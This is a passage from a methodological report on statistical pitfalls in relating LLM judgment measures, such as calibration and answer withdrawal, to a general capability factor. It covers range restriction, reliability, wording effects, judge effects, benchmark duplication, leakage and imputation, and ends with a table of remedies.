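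Opposite trends in different families can also cancel out when the models are pooled. Cacioli's true-or-false task gives an example, although the trends in it are uncertain. If the small, medium and large models in each family count as 1, 2 and 3, size correlates with the withdrawal gap at -1.00 in Qwen, 1.00 in GPT-5.4 and -0.87 in Gemma. Across all nine models, the correlation is -0.25. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that size hardly matters, when it might matter a great deal but in different directions depending on the family.

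Three models per family are far too few to show whether two measures are related within a family. Even when the measures are unrelated, their correlation across three models will be above 0.95 or below -0.95 about one time in five. It is better to subtract each family's average from its models' scores and analyse all the families together, allowing the slope to differ between them. If the slopes differ by more than chance would explain, the analyst should report them separately.

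### The range of models

As the earlier example with two ability tests showed, a narrower range of models weakens a correlation. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, reducing the spread of capability to a fraction *u* of its original value changes a correlation *r* to:

*u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

If a judgment measure correlates at 0.67 with capability across models of all strengths, the correlation drops to 0.41 among leading models with half the spread in capability, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 20 models. A correlation of 0.20 rises to 0.38 if adding weaker and stronger models doubles the spread. The judgment measure is the same in each example, and each correlation is correct for its own sample.

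A narrower range could also explain why Krakauer found a weaker first component in the later of his two groups of models. Average scores on his five benchmarks rose from 59% in the earlier group to 80% in the later one, which left less room below the maximum score for models to differ. His fitted curves for the best scores level off at 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond.

Reliability also falls in a narrow sample. If real differences between models account for 90% of a test's variance in a mixed sample, halving the standard deviation of those differences cuts their share from 0.9 to 0.225 of the original variance. The noise stays at 0.1, so reliability drops from 0.90 to 0.225 / 0.325 = 0.69. The very high reliabilities that Ilić and Gignac report for models of 100 million parameters and up may therefore not hold among current leading models.

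A sample that includes weak models is suitable for testing whether judgment has improved along with capability over several generations. A narrower sample without them is more relevant for choosing between current models, even though its correlations will be lower.

### Noise in the judgment measure

Random error weakens correlations by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

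If a judgment measure with a reliability of 0.30 correlates at 0.30 with a capability score whose reliability is 0.90, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.30 / √(0.30 × 0.90) = 0.58. The general factor then accounts for about a third of the real differences in judgment, compared with 9% when calculated from the raw correlation. With these reliabilities, the highest possible raw correlation between the two measures is 0.52.

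Measurement noise can make ability tests seem less closely related than they are. Among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, reliability ranges from 0.72 for a set of 29 mathematics questions to 0.97 for a history test. The correlations between these tests average 0.65 in the published table, though the text gives 0.63. Correcting each correlation for the reliabilities of the two tests raises the average to 0.75, close to the average of 0.73 for all 12 tests. Noise is therefore enough to explain why the short tests seemed less closely related.

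Noise doesn't explain every low correlation, though. Cacioli split his six tasks into two halves, which correlated at 0.51, and estimated from this that the full set has a reliability of 0.68. If the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.95, correcting for noise raises his correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal gap only from 0.16 to 0.20. The correction removes a bias, but it also widens the interval, to about -0.37 to 0.70.

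The reliability of 0.68 may also be too high, because it depends on which tasks went into which half. Cacioli also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.54, which doesn't depend on a particular split. For six tasks, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.16 between tasks. He considers this consistent with research showing that people's self-monitoring varies from one subject area to another. But he gave each item to each model only once, so we can't tell from the data how much of the disagreement comes from real differences between tasks and how much from noise.

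### Single runs, wording and cut-offs

Repeating a test is the obvious way to measure its noise, yet many studies run each test only once. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models give more reliable scores than people because models have no changing moods or physical states. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the randomness of the models' output to zero and still got the unstable TruthfulQA scores described earlier.

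If a quarter of the marks change from run to run, a model's score on TruthfulQA's 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. On a 75-question test, the standard error would be about 4 points, enough to reorder many of the models in the studies above.

When one model service was retested after two months, its marks on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions differed from those in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' earlier records. Ordinary variation would have changed about 2%. The company behind the service had probably changed the model, or how it ran, without changing its name. A researcher who takes capability scores from one month and judgment scores from another may therefore be correlating scores from two different models.

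Wording is harder to deal with, because repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal its effect. Suppose 40% of the variance in a humility score comes from a lasting tendency, 40% from how each model happens to react to the wording, and 20% from random variation between runs. Two runs with the same prompt would correlate at 0.80, so the test would look reliable. Two runs with different prompts would correlate at 0.40. If scores were averaged over four wordings, with one run each, the lasting tendency would account for 40 / (40 + 10 + 5) = 73% of the variance.

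Wording can have very large effects on judgment measures. Sun and colleagues found that extra instructions changed which agents reported conflicts most often. Wording can also affect ability tests. Kearns cites several studies in which a paraphrase, or different names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed benchmark scores.

Sorting models into groups loses further information. If two measures correlate at 0.50 and the analyst splits one of them at the median into "high" and "low", the correlation drops to 0.40. If the cut-off puts only one model in twenty on one side, it drops to 0.24. Cacioli sorts his models into three profiles by how often they keep their answers and how wide their withdrawal gap is. Moving the cut-offs by five percentage points changes the profile of nine or ten of the 20 models, so the classification is not stable, although he describes the chosen values as a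 "stability plateau". The gap itself is a better measure for a factor analysis than the profiles.

Tests that are too easy also hide differences between models. On Cacioli's task about magnitudes, six of the 11 models in the published table got at most two of the 88 questions wrong. A difference of one or two questions at that level could easily be chance, so the task can hardly rank the best models. A judgment test has the same problem if nearly all models pass or nearly all fail.

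### False signs of a judgment dimension

Noise in the capability score can make a separate judgment dimension appear where none exists. Suppose that calibration and resistance to pressure each load at 0.80 on the general factor and have nothing else in common, so they correlate at 0.64. The researcher doesn't observe the general factor, only a capability score with a reliability of 0.80, which correlates at √0.80 = 0.89 with the factor. Each judgment measure then correlates at 0.80 × 0.89 = 0.72 with the capability score. The score therefore accounts for only 0.51 of the 0.64 correlation between the two measures, leaving a residual of 0.13.

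With enough models, that residual would be statistically significant, so a larger sample would only make the mistake look more certain. Fitting the general factor and the judgment measures together corrects this by allowing for error in each test.

A shared judge can also leave a residual correlation between two judgment tests, while random mistakes by the judge add noise and lower every correlation. Replacing the judge in one of the tests separates the two effects. If the residual correlation then disappears, it probably came from the shared judge.

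Judge failures can also change the sample. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete answers from 169 models but used only 134 in their factor analysis, because the judge failed to mark at least one answer from each of the other 35. If judges fail more often on unusual answers, excluding models this way removes those whose behaviour differs most.

### Duplicated and leaked ability tests

Near-identical ability tests make the general factor look stronger, as described earlier, and also change what it measures. Suppose four benchmarks all correlate at 0.40 with one another. The first principal component explains 55% of the variance, and each benchmark loads at 0.74. If two near-perfect copies of the first benchmark are added, the component explains 62% of the variance. The copied benchmark's loading rises to 0.95 and the loadings of the other three fall to 0.59, so the general factor now mostly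 measures what the copied benchmark tests.

The effect on a judgment measure can go either way:

| The judgment measure correlates with | Correlation with the component before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| The copied benchmark at 0.40, the others at 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| The copied benchmark at 0.10, the others at 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

A calibration test built from exam questions might load heavily on a general factor defined by exam-style tests like Ilić and Gignac's, while a test of advice on personal dilemmas might not. An analyst can average nearly identical benchmarks into one score before the analysis, or leave out each group of similar benchmarks in turn and check whether the loading changes.

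Contamination, where benchmark questions or close variants of them end up in a model's training data, is another source of shared variance. A model that has seen several benchmarks will do better on all of them, so their scores correlate more strongly without any greater ability. Kearns names contamination as a reason to distrust individual benchmarks, and Krakauer adds that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks. Neither estimates how much of the general factor comes from this.

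Leaked capability questions can make judgment look more or less separate from capability than it is, depending on whether the judgment questions have leaked too. Suppose an unpublished judgment test correlates at 0.60 with true ability, and contamination accounts for a quarter of the variance in the capability score. The observed correlation drops to 0.60 × √0.75 = 0.52, so judgment looks more separate than it is. If the judgment test has leaked to the same models, their scores on both tests rise together, and judgment seems to follow capability more closely. Avoiding the problem would require unpublished questions for both tests, and even those stop being secret once a developer can collect them from its own query records.

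### Filling in missing scores

Few tables of benchmark scores are complete. In Krakauer's table, 30 of the 39 models have a score for MMLU but only four have one for IFEval. Early models predate the newer benchmarks, and developers of late models often stop reporting the old ones, so the gaps aren't random. He took most of the scores from developers' reports, so developers also influenced which results are available.

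Filling in missing scores with predictions makes measures look more closely related than they are. For example, a judgment measure might correlate at 0.30 with capability. If half the models lack a judgment score and the analyst predicts it from capability, the predicted scores lie on a line, without the scatter that real scores have. The correlation across all the models then rises to 0.41, or to 0.58 if four-fifths of the scores are missing.

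Epoch AI fills in missing scores by averaging those of similar models, which inflates correlations less. With five equally weighted models and half the scores missing, this would raise the correlation of 0.30 to about 0.38. When a model has results at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark. Models tested at more settings have more chances of a high score on every benchmark, which could slightly strengthen the general factor.

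Parallel analysis guards against this only if the random tables go through the same steps as the real one. Epoch AI compares its components with those in random data "of the same shape", but doesn't say whether the random tables had the same gaps, filled in the same way. If the random tables had no gaps, the threshold for the borderline second component was too low.

Dropping models with missing scores avoids inventing scores, but it may change the mix of models in the sample. Kearns dropped 181 such models after checking that the missing results had no relation to size, release date or overall performance. When there is a relation, it is better to estimate the loadings directly from the available scores, or to fill the gaps many times with realistic random variation and see how much the results change.

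### Directions and remedies

In the table, "loads" means the flaw makes judgment seem to follow the general factor more closely than it does. "Separate" means the flaw makes judgment seem more independent than it is, by lowering its loading or by creating a false judgment dimension.

| Flaw | Favours | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few models | Either; "separate" if readers take a non-significant result as zero | Report intervals; use at least 85 independent models to detect 0.30 |
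| Related models | Either, with too much confidence | Resample whole families; analyse trends within families |
| Very weak and very strong models together | Loads | Report the range; repeat the analysis among similar models |
| Leading models only | Separate | Add weaker models, or correct for the narrow range |
| Noisy judgment test | Separate | Repeat runs, use several wordings, and correct for reliability |
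| Arbitrary cut-offs | Separate | Analyse the original scores |
| Test too easy or too hard | Separate | Choose questions that still distinguish the models |
| Noisy capability score | Separate, through a false judgment dimension | Use many varied ability tests and model their errors |
| Same judge for several judgment tests | Separate, through a false judgment dimension | Use different judges and some tests marked by formula |
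| Near-identical ability tests | Either, depending on what the copies test | Merge the copies; leave out one group of tests at a time |
| Leaked ability questions | Separate if only the ability tests have leaked; loads if both have | Use unpublished questions for both |
| Missing scores filled in by prediction | Loads | Use available scores directly, or fill gaps repeatedly with random scatter |
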